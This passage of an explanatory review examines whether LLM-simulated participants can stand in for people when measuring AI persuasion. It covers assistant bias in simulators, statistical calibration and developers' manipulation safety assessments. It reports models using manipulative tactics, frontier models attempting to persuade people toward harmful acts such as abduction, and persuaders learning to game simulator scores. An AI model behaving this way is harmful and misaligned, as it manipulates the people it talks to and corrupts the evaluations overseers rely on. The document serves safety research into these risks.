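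That conclusion sets an unrealistic standard for a simulator. Two parents can have similar conversations up to the point where one pays and the other leaves. A model given only the conversation can't distinguish them, so even its best possible prediction will somewhat overstate the non-buyer's interest and understate the buyer's. The new instruction produced this pattern. Across the whole sample, it cut the average error from 0.24 of a stage to −0.04, which suggests that a prompt can remove much of the excess agreeableness on average. The study covers one service, and no human checked the model's classifications.

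None of these comparisons proves that training caused the difference. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* by directly changing a model's internal activity. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the assistant role from its average in the user role, which gave a direction from assistant to user. This direction pointed away from most traits associated with assistants, including being accommodating and cooperative.

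The researchers then pushed the model along this direction while it predicted when real users would abandon a conversation. The share of conversations in which it predicted an exit rose from 48% to 67%, but its timing barely improved. It predicted the correct turn at most 5.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight turns at random. The strongest push often made it predict an exit in the first few turns, although all the real users had stayed until the eighth. In simulated maths tutoring, pushing the model towards the user role also exaggerated the behaviour described in the personas.

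This is good evidence that something related to the assistant role makes simulated users stay too long. No one has tested whether it also makes them change their minds too easily. A direct test would be to run the same persuasion experiment on one model before and after its chat training. Lin and colleagues mention some evidence that models without this training flatter less and keep to a persona better.

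Training can also make a simulation understate a message's effect. In the immigration survey by Lin and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same answers after either message. The researchers think this is probably because Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive topics, though their sample for this model was small. Safety testers who used it to play voters might conclude that a political message was harmless.

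### Missing stakes, fatigue, relationships and memory

A simulated buyer has no money to lose, so simulations should overstate how often people take actions that cost money. The matchmaking data give this prediction only limited support. The simulated non-buyers deliberated far more than the real ones, but the share of non-buyers who seemed about to pay was 4.3% in both groups. To test the effect of stakes, researchers could randomly assign people to real or imaginary money, use the same persuader for both groups, and compare each group with the same simulation. If the simulation matched only the people with imaginary money, the missing stakes would explain the gap. No published comparison between people and synthetic participants appears to have used this design.

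Fatigue probably also makes measured human effects smaller than simulated ones. In the grocery experiment by Gui and Toubia, each person answered 40 questions in a row, while the model started afresh for every question. Tired people skip text. If a message moves attentive readers by 10 points but 30% of participants don't read it, the measured effect is 7 points. A simulation that was exactly right about attentive readers would still predict 10. Researchers could test this by placing the same message early or late in a long survey.

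People may accept advice from a friend, or from a chatbot they have used for months, that they would reject from a stranger. A synthetic participant has only the shared history that its prompt contains, so it may understate the influence of a trusted source or overstate the influence of a company that has disappointed the person it simulates.

Missing memory could also bias results in either direction. Most synthetic participants exist for only one conversation, so they can't later forget an argument or discuss it with their family. Treating their final answer as a lasting change would therefore overstate the effect. But a single conversation would also hide any influence that builds up over many. Giving the model a longer history doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because Jeong and colleagues found that the internal activity linked to the user role weakens as a simulated conversation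 goes on. For relationships and memory, the direction of the error is only a plausible guess.

### Errors on the human side

Some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect simulator, because the human results also contain errors. Noisy ratings weaken correlations but don't shift the average effect, so they can't explain why simulations of the same kind repeatedly overstate average change.

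Participants who want to please the experimenter can shift the average. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for a policy can guess what answer the researchers want. Comparison with a control group that talked about something else doesn't remove this bias, because the control group doesn't feel the same pressure. The measured human effect will then be too large, and a simulator that correctly predicted sincere changes of opinion would seem to understate persuasion. Researchers could estimate the bias by telling some participants that the study's hypothesis is a large change of opinion and others that it is no change.

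The same simulation can look accurate or inaccurate depending on who participates in the human study. In the τ-bench experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate of 50% nearly matched the 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English, but the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A study that recruited only the first group would have found almost no average error.

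Paid participants who act out a task are also an imperfect standard. Chen points out that someone paid to book a flight in an experiment can't genuinely decide not to travel. This makes participants look more cooperative than real customers, which hides some of the simulation's agreeableness. Acting out a task may also cause mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues found that the user was mainly responsible for 62% of failed conversations when the user was a person and 40% when it was a model. Some participants may have misread instructions about somebody else's order, which a customer with a real order wouldn't need.

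The timing of the human measurement also matters, because effects usually fade after the conversation. A simulator trained mainly on what people believe in everyday life might predict the smaller change that lasts. It would then appear to understate the effect when compared with immediate ratings, but might be close to the effect that remains a month later. This possibility is untested, and a second human survey would be enough to test it.

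### Why one simulator can err in both directions

Several of these causes can operate at once and partly cancel out. Suppose a simulator has only two faults. It already contains most of the facts in any message, and its tendency to agree adds 8 points to every persuasive effect.

| | Message full of new facts | Emotional appeal with no new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | 20 | 2 |
| Simulated effect before agreeableness | 4 | 2 |
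| Added by agreeableness | 8 | 8 |
| Total simulated effect | 12 | 10 |

The simulator understates the effect of the factual message by 8 points and overstates the effect of the emotional appeal by 8 points. A researcher who had tested it only on emotional appeals might divide all its predictions by five, and would then predict an effect of 2.4 points for the factual message, when the human effect is 20.

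No study has separated these causes, so any account of how they affected the earlier results is an inference. In the environmental experiment by Doudkin and colleagues, every message encouraged an answer that sounds responsible. Agreeableness would have raised the simulated effect, and so would drift if the model treated a message about plastic waste as evidence that the reader cared about it. The invented participants' starting beliefs could have added further error. Because the topic was familiar, excess knowledge would have reduced the effect, but apparently not by enough to offset the other causes.

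The rational bot in the experiments by Moore and colleagues had the opposite faults. It chose by a fixed rule, so chat training could not make it agreeable and no message could change who it was. It was less likely than people to go along with a suggestion, so its results underestimated how often people would be persuaded.

Models that predict belief change from a transcript fall between these cases. They observe the conversation instead of taking part, which reduces the pressure to agree, and the real person's replies limit drift. They can still overweight textual cues that matter little to people. Because fewer causes bias their predictions in a single direction, their errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, as they did for the four models in the PUPPET study.

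## When a simulated result can stand in for a human one

Dividing every result by the same number won't correct a simulator whose errors change with the message. Hullman and colleagues compare two ways of dealing with such errors. In heuristic validation, researchers check a simulator against people in related studies and trust it in a new study that has no human participants. In statistical calibration, they collect some human data in the new study and use it to correct the simulated results. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but argue that firm conclusions about people require statistical calibration.

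### Trusting a simulator because of earlier studies

Suppose synthetic participants match people's responses to ten messages about climate policy, and a researcher then tests an eleventh message only on synthetic participants. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on Ludwig and co-workers, describe two conditions that make this safe.

The model's training data must not contain the kind of material the researcher is testing. Otherwise the model may do well on messages already tested on people because it has memorised them, and worse on new ones. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to use material newer than the model. Alternatively, they can list every version of an experiment that interests them, such as each combination of topic, length and tone, and test a random sample of the list on people. The model's accuracy on that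 sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some versions.

The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a persuader and 1,000 don't, and 40% of each group sign a petition, so the persuader has no effect. A simulation predicts 90% of the 2,000 decisions correctly, but all 200 of its errors are predictions that someone who talked to the persuader will sign when they don't. It therefore predicts that 60% of that group will sign, compared with 40% of the other group, an effect of 20 percentage points. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

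A researcher can't confirm this second condition without human outcomes from the new study, and a researcher who already has enough of those outcomes has little need for the simulation.

### Simulating first and testing afterwards

Uncorrected simulation is easiest to justify when a human study will follow. A team with a hundred possible messages can't afford to test them all properly on people, and small pilot studies give noisy results. The team can use simulations to find confusing questions before paying participants, and to help choose which messages to test first. If a message does well in simulation but is useless, the team wastes some money but doesn't reach a false conclusion, because the human study will show that it doesn't work.

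How useful a simulation is for screening messages depends on how well it separates effective messages from ineffective ones. Suppose 10 of 100 messages work, and the simulation selects 8 of them. If it also selects 27 of the 90 that don't work, 23% of its selections are effective, compared with 10% for messages chosen at random. If it selects 63 of the 90, only 11% are effective, and the simulation has hardly helped. The models that replicated psychology and management experiments were close to the second case, since they produced significant effects in most cases where the original studies had found none.

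Small effects are especially hard to screen for. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both errors were on smaller effects. Good messages that are wrongly rejected also go unnoticed, because they never reach people. Testing a few of the rejected messages on people would show how many good ones the simulation misses.

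### Prediction-powered inference

Statistical calibration can give unbiased results even when the simulator is badly wrong. One widely used form is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates an average such as the mean belief shift in three steps:

1. Simulate the outcome for a large sample of people, using only their background details, and average the results.
2. Measure the real outcome for a smaller sample from the same population, and simulate those people too.
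3. Calculate the average human-minus-simulated difference in the smaller sample, and add it to the average from the first step.

estimate = average simulated outcome in the large sample + average (human − simulated) outcome in the human sample

Suppose the average simulated belief shift is 12 points across 100,000 profiles. Among 500 people who take part in the real experiment, the average simulated shift is 11 points and the average human shift is 5. The human shift is 6 points smaller, so the estimate is 12 − 6, or 6 points.

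This is 1 point higher than the human average because the simulated versions of the 500 participants moved 1 point less than the simulated population did. That suggests that the sample happened to contain people who were slightly harder to persuade than average. But if the simulator predicts individuals poorly, much of that 1-point difference may mean nothing, and adding all of it can make the estimate noisier. A tuned version, called PPI++, adds only part of it:

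estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average in the large sample − simulated average in the human sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version. With practically unlimited simulations, the best λ is the correlation between human and simulated outcomes, multiplied by the human standard deviation and divided by the simulated one. If the correlation is 0.4 and the standard deviations are equal, λ is 0.4 and the estimate is 5.4 points.

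Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many human participants such a method saves. With unlimited simulations and the best λ, the precision is equal to that of a purely human study with

equivalent number of people = n / (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number of human participants and ρ here is the ordinary correlation between human and simulated outcomes. For 500 people and a correlation of 0.4, this is 500 / 0.84, or about 595. The table compares the two versions when human and simulated outcomes have equal spread.

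| Correlation | 500 people with tuned PPI are worth | 500 people with plain PPI are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.4 | 595 | 417 |
| 0.6 | 781 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 | 1,250 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the plain version gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the simulation would. The tuned version's gain of 95 people is an upper limit, because with only 1,000 simulated profiles the study would be as precise as one with about 560 people.

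The formula uses the observed correlation, uncorrected for noise, so unreliable ratings reduce the saving. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, with a correlation of about 0.2, would add the equivalent of only about 20 people to a sample of 500.

Gains in practice have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. Another project, which used 100 human responses to each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

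To estimate a treatment effect, a researcher can correct the persuaded group and the control group separately, then subtract the control result from the persuaded result. This also removes errors that differ between the groups, like those in the petition example. But the researcher needs new human data for every new persuader or message. If ranking fifteen models would take 1,000 people per model, simulations with a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the total from 15,000 people to about 12,600.

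Prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires that the simulated profiles and the human participants come from the same population, or that the researcher know how to reweight them. The model's training data must not include these participants' answers. The human sample must also be large enough to measure the simulator's error reliably, and a sample that large may be enough to answer the question without the simulation.

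### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Waiting to see whether a cancer drug prevents deaths can take years, so medical researchers may measure whether it shrinks tumours instead. Tumour size is then a surrogate endpoint, an outcome measured in place of the one that matters. A simulated belief shift has a similar role when it is used in place of a human action.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still mislead about a treatment's effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with cardiac deaths. Regulators approved it, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of such deaths. In this "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

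Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, explain how this can happen with an invented example. For 70% of patients, a drug steadies the heartbeat, but a steady heartbeat raises their chance of survival only from 98% to 99%. The other 30% almost always die without a steady heartbeat, and the drug lowers their chance of having one from 98% to 79%. Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a steady heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a steady heartbeat raises survival by 30 points. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted increase in survival of about 19 points, but the drug actually lowers survival by 5 points because it steadies the heartbeat in the patients whose survival hardly depends on it.

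The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once a researcher knows the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received should not help predict the outcome any further. In a persuasion study, two people who end with a rating of 70 should be equally likely to sign a petition, whether or not they talked to the persuader.

The UK petition experiments suggest that belief fails this test. The conversations increased signing mainly among existing supporters, whose ratings changed little. So among people with the same high rating, those who had talked to the persuader were probably more likely to sign than those who had not.

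### A persuader that raises belief and reduces action

Yin and colleagues point out that meeting Prentice's criterion does not rule out the paradox. Suppose people sign a petition only if they rate their agreement at 80 or more. A forceful persuader wins over some of the petition's opponents but puts off a few of its supporters.

| Group | People | Rating without persuader | Rating with persuader | Signatures without persuader | Signatures with persuader |
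|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm supporters | 20 | 85 | 85 | 20 | 20 |
| Supporters who dislike pressure | 10 | 85 | 75 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 46.5 | 59.5 | 30 | 20 |

Average agreement rises by 13 points, but the number of signatures falls by a third. Signing depends only on whether a person's final rating reaches a threshold, so the ratings meet Prentice's criterion. A researcher who had everyone's final rating and knew the threshold could predict the fall in signatures. A simulation that reproduced only the average shift, even perfectly, would make the persuader look effective.

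The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for spotting such cases, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. For persuasion, they become:

- Could the persuader discourage the action directly, for example by making people reluctant to hand over an email address?
- Could something else, such as an interest in politics, explain why people who agree more also act more?
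- Could the persuader change the beliefs of one group when only another group's actions depend on belief?

The petition experiments found no such reversal. But they give reason to worry about the last question, because the conversations changed attitudes mainly in some groups of people and signing mainly in others.

### Simulated outcomes as surrogates

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies these ideas to synthetic participants by treating the simulated answer as a surrogate for the human one. Researchers first use human data to learn how the two are related. They might find, for example, that people whose simulated rating is 70 give an average real rating of 58. They then use this relationship to convert simulated ratings into estimates of human ratings in an experiment without human participants.

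A simulated answer can stand in for a human one only if it meets Prentice's criterion and the relationship between simulated and human answers stays the same in the new experiment. The numbers can differ, since the conversion handles differences in size. A conversion based on emotional appeals could fail for a message full of facts, and researchers generally can't tell whether it has without human outcomes for the new message. Persson and colleagues therefore describe experiments on simulated answers as "correct only by assumption", and note that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

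One test of the method used the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments run by the website Upworthy. As in other cases, the uncorrected simulation understated people's response. It recovered only 39% of the human treatment effect, and the conversion closed the gap.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, used the same archive to test whether automated scores could predict which changes would work. Across 183 changes, the automated effects were weakly related to the human effects, even though both were measured precisely. Under his decision rule, a change is approved or rejected on the automated score only when the risk of error is low enough, and all 183 needed a test with real users. The two results are compatible because a conversion can correct the average effect even when the simulator can't distinguish better headlines from worse ones.

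Schultzberg also proves that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion within every experiment while its treatment effects give no information about the human effects across experiments. The reverse can also happen. Evidence that a simulator predicts individuals well is therefore not enough to tell whether a new version of a model is more persuasive. That requires both a simulated and a human effect for each of many earlier versions.

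### Optimising a persuader against a simulator

Developers can also use a simulator to improve a persuader, by training the persuader on simulated conversations or keeping the versions that score highest. This can weaken the correlation between simulated and human results that researchers found when they validated the simulator.

Selection alone weakens the correlation between simulated and human effects. Suppose both are normally distributed across many versions of a persuader, with a correlation of 0.8. Among the tenth of versions with the highest simulated effects, the correlation is only about 0.48. These versions have similar simulated scores, so the simulator's errors account for more of the remaining differences between them.

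Training can do more damage because the persuader can learn messages that work only on the simulator. In an invented example, each time the persuader repeats its conclusion, the simulated effect rises by 3 points, but the human effect falls by 1 point because people find the repetition irritating.

| Version | Effect of its arguments | Repetitions | Simulated effect | Human effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
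| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 21 | 1 |

A researcher who validated the simulator on versions A, B and C would find a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and human effects, because these versions differ mainly in the quality of their arguments. Training then produces D and E by adding repetition. Among C, D and E the correlation is −1, and the version with the highest simulated effect is the least persuasive of all five to people. This could happen in practice, since the ordinary simulated persuadee in the belief-tracing experiments moved further in response to repetition alone than to GPT-5's arguments.

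Optimising against an LLM judge carries a similar risk. Schultzberg shows that a judge can reverse the direction of an improvement if its accuracy differs between the old and new versions. If it is equally accurate for both, it only changes the improvement's apparent size. Suppose the old version persuades 50% of people and the new one 45%. The judge correctly counts everyone who was persuaded, but it also counts some unpersuaded people as persuaded: 10% of them for the old version and 30% for the new one, because the new one sounds more confident. The measured rates are then 55% for the old version and 61.5% for the new one, so the less persuasive version scores higher.

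A company may miss such failures if it releases high-scoring versions immediately and tests only the doubtful ones on people. It then has no human data on the high-scoring versions, and the results for the doubtful ones may look the same as before. Schultzberg recommends also testing a random share of the high-scoring versions on people.

### Choosing tests to fit the claim

Researchers can also avoid asking whether a simulator is "valid" in general. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, offer eleven tests, from which researchers choose those that bear on the claim they want to make. The tests draw on twenty sources of human data, and the researchers used them to compare nine models. For persuasion, the matching might look like this:

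| Claim | Human evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 60% of people would agree after reading the message | The distribution of people's answers after reading it |
| The message raises agreement by 5 points | The difference between treatment and control groups of people |
| The message affects young people most | The treatment effect in each age group |
| The message makes people sign a petition | The number of people who actually sign |

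A simulation can score worse on some of the eleven tests by being too consistent. People often change their answer when researchers repeat a question, so a synthetic participant that always gives the same answer is unrealistic.

Chidichimo and colleagues found that models often answered too consistently and used too little of the response scale. More detailed profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others. Good results in one area did not guarantee them elsewhere, so the researchers report each test separately and set no universal pass mark. All four researchers work at the company Artificial Societies, so they have a commercial interest in synthetic research being usable.

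Anyone who claims that a simulation and a human study agree should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and account for the uncertainty in both results. Suppose the limit is 2 points, the simulated effect is known precisely to be 6, and the human effect is 5 with a 95% interval from 3 to 7. The estimates differ by only 1 point, but the true difference could be as large as 3, so the human study is too small to support the claim.

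### Planting faults to check the checks

A validation score is useful only if it falls when the simulation gets worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by adding ten faults, one at a time, to simulated users working with AI agents on tasks such as building a web app. The faults included pursuing a different goal from the real user's, stopping too early, and approving broken or incomplete work.

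Evaluation methods from three earlier projects detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for simulated users with no faults. A team that used such a score to choose a simulator could pick one that accepts bad work far too readily.

Zhou and colleagues designed a new set of measures that detected all ten faults. They developed these measures in response to gaps they had found, so a fairer test would use faults planted by someone else. The scores for whole-group behaviour also could not distinguish damaged groups from undamaged ones when half or fewer of the simulated users accepted broken work.

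The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every measure. One simulator came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, but others behaved more like real users, both in aggregate and in individual sessions. Whether a simulator behaves realistically and whether it ranks agents usefully are therefore separate questions. However, the same judge model labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so its errors could have affected the comparison.

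Researchers could plant faults in persuasion simulations too. They could tell some simulated persuadees to accept every argument, others never to change their minds, and others to change their stated beliefs but not their actions. If a validation score stayed the same when persuadees accepted every argument, it would not be evidence that the simulator measures how strongly a model persuades people.

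## Simulated participants in safety assessment of AI manipulation

Companies that develop AI models now publish assessments of how well those models could manipulate people. Some companies tested the model on people and others only on another model, so similar claims of low risk can rest on very different evidence.

### What developers and regulators use

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for each of several dangers, the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so add to the severe harm expected without generative AI. The definition does not quantify "substantially", and Google calls the level exploratory. If a model stays below it, Google considers the manipulation risk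 acceptable for release. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which can draw on test results and expert opinion, to get a warning before a model reaches the level.

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under an earlier version of this framework and measured the main outcome in people. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read flashcards. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Google used simulated users only to help measure how often the model tried to manipulate.

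Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, object that this study was too small to show that Gemini 3 Pro was no more manipulative than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The odds that a participant changed sides were more than twice as high with the newer model, but the margins of error were very wide. For example, suppose two models each talk to 100 people who disagree with them. One wins over 30, and the other, with double the odds, wins over 46. A study of that size would fail to find a significant difference about a third of the time.

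Kowal and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, go further and say that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely the more effective persuader. The best single estimate supports this, but the margin of error is wide enough to be compatible with no change. This objection applies more to the comparison between the two models than to the alert threshold, which is a separate test.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, relied on a simulated target. The only manipulation test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is MakeMeSay, the codeword game from the nine-method comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues. The target was Grok 3 Mini with reasoning switched off. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at a particularly simple test.

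That conclusion assumes that any model able to manipulate people would also do well at this game. But a model can fail against a simulated target and still persuade people, as o3 did in the hidden-information games by Moore and colleagues. MakeMeSay also doesn't measure a change in belief or a costly action. xAI did test the model before adding safeguards, so refusals are less likely to have caused the low score.

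In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory also used models as the targets of persuasion. Ten models tried to reverse another model's attitude and succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts. In a second experiment, they tried to change its vote and succeeded in 65% to 94% of attempts. The researchers conclude that current reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones and pose critical safety risks. They also summarise an earlier experiment with people, in which more capable models tended to persuade more often, but they did not test the ten new models on people.

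The two simulated experiments ranked the ten models very differently. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate for attitudes and the highest for votes, and the rank correlation between the two success rates was only about 0.10. With ten models, the standard error is about 0.33, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

The scores also depend heavily on the persuadee. The Shanghai researchers attribute the high success rates they measured partly to training that rewards models for pleasing users, and they retrained two persuadees to resist. Retraining the smaller one, Qwen-2.5-7B, cut its average shift in opinion by about 60%. It also changed the ranking of the eight persuaders tested on that model. OpenAI's o4-mini moved from last place to third, and the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.16. The persuaders had not changed, so an assessor who saw only the second set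 of scores could wrongly conclude that they had become safer.

As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A simulated change of mind is at best indirect evidence of harm to people. Human experiments give more direct evidence, but for ethical reasons they must stop well short of significant harm.

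### Google DeepMind's human studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger assessment with people. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on investment and one on health.

About a third of the participants in each study read flip cards that favoured one side. Another third talked for at least five rounds with the model, which pursued a hidden aim but had instructions not to deceive them or invent information. The remaining third talked with the model after the researchers had told it to use manipulative tactics.

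Everyone rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. A belief counted as "strengthened" if a person who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. It counted as "flipped" if a person who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

Participants then chose whether to take two actions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the investment studies, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus, worth $1 in the US, on the strategy they had chosen. They believed that a replay of past markets could double or halve the stake. In the health studies, they could ask to speak to a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

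The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Outcome | Flip cards | Model with a hidden aim | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
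| Investment | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment | Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

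The model had its largest effects in the investment studies, where it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides and led more people to stake their bonus. In the policy studies, it changed beliefs and increased petition signing, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. In the health studies, it had no detectable effect on either action. When given only a hidden aim, it strengthened health beliefs less often than the flip cards did.

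The researchers conclude that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health compared with flip cards, but they acknowledge that this apparent order depends partly on the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and the investment cards like analysts' opinions, and the health cards strengthened beliefs more than three times as often as the investment cards. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in the health studies and 49% in the investment studies. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

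Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to take action in the policy and health studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A simulation that matches British participants could therefore be wrong about Indian ones, and one that measures only belief could rank the countries in the wrong order for action.

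*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the studies, warns that even human participants' behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict their behaviour outside it. The participants also knew they were taking part in some kind of test.

### Frequent tactics and effective tactics

The policy studies give little support for the idea that models using more manipulative tactics reliably change more minds, so they give assessors little reason to count tactics instead of running a human experiment. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the share of its responses that contained a tactic more than tripled, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly. For flipped beliefs, the difference was about 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 10. The extra tactics may have helped somewhat, but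 nowhere near in proportion to their number.

The instruction did strengthen more beliefs in the investment studies and flip more in the health studies. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so these results can't show whether the tactics were responsible.

People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it blamed another group or encouraged distrust of the people and institutions around them. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the researchers did not assign tactics at random. A model might appeal to guilt mainly when someone resists, which would make guilt look ineffective. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests. Shen and colleagues found a similarly weak link in PUPPET between detected tactics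 and the size of belief shifts.

The count is uncertain. The LLM judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with people's labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Agreement between experts and ordinary annotators was not much better than chance, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation.

Manipulative tactics were also more frequent with simulated participants than with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues generated policy conversations in which a model played the participant, with personas that varied in expertise and resistance. The tested model used a tactic in 64.5% of responses when told to manipulate and 22.3% when it only had a hidden aim, compared with 30.3% and 8.8% with real people. The instruction to manipulate roughly tripled the rate in both settings, so the simulation captured its relative effect, but the simulated rates were more than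 double those with real people.

The researchers think real and simulated participants probably behaved differently enough to cause this gap. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read its messages, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, replacing people with models can distort a measure of propensity, even though that measure doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind.

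### Testing whether a model tries

FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval deliberately leaves success out. In Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, an attempt is any content that apparently aims to shape a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user of a statement.
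2. A second model plays the user. It starts with a belief in the statement of 0 to 20 out of 100 and explains why it disagrees.
3. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade. A separate check identifies refusals.

The simulated user gives the persuader something to answer, but its final belief does not affect the score. The test covers 600 statements in six equal groups, from harmless facts to clearly harmful actions such as abducting people for ransom.

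In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measure whether models attempt to persuade rather than whether they succeed, mainly because researchers can't ethically try to persuade people to commit serious crimes and can't trust simulated people to show how real people would respond. An attempt that fails on one person may also succeed on another, so a low success rate in a test would not make the attempt harmless.

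Models differed widely in the test. In 2025, even the cautious Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in around 30% of the clearly harmful cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than 10%, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Gemini's rate was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot, while the amount of reasoning made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which presented the task as research, Gemini's rate was 75%.

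In a more favourable finding from Google's own assessment, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism, and few of its responses were overtly harmful. Both results may be right, because a model can refuse to help a user commit a crime but agree to persuade someone else to commit it. Kowal and colleagues report that leading models refused almost all direct requests for help with a crime, while many complied with requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

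A measure of attempts can't show how much harm would follow. The number of people a model persuades depends on three quantities:

people persuaded = requests × share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose people make 100,000 such requests. One model attempts 90% of them and another 5%. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds for both models, the first persuades 90 people and the second 5. If one in 100 succeeds, the figures are 900 and 50. As long as both models are equally effective, the test shows that the first would persuade 18 times as many people as the second, but not whether it would persuade 90 or 900.

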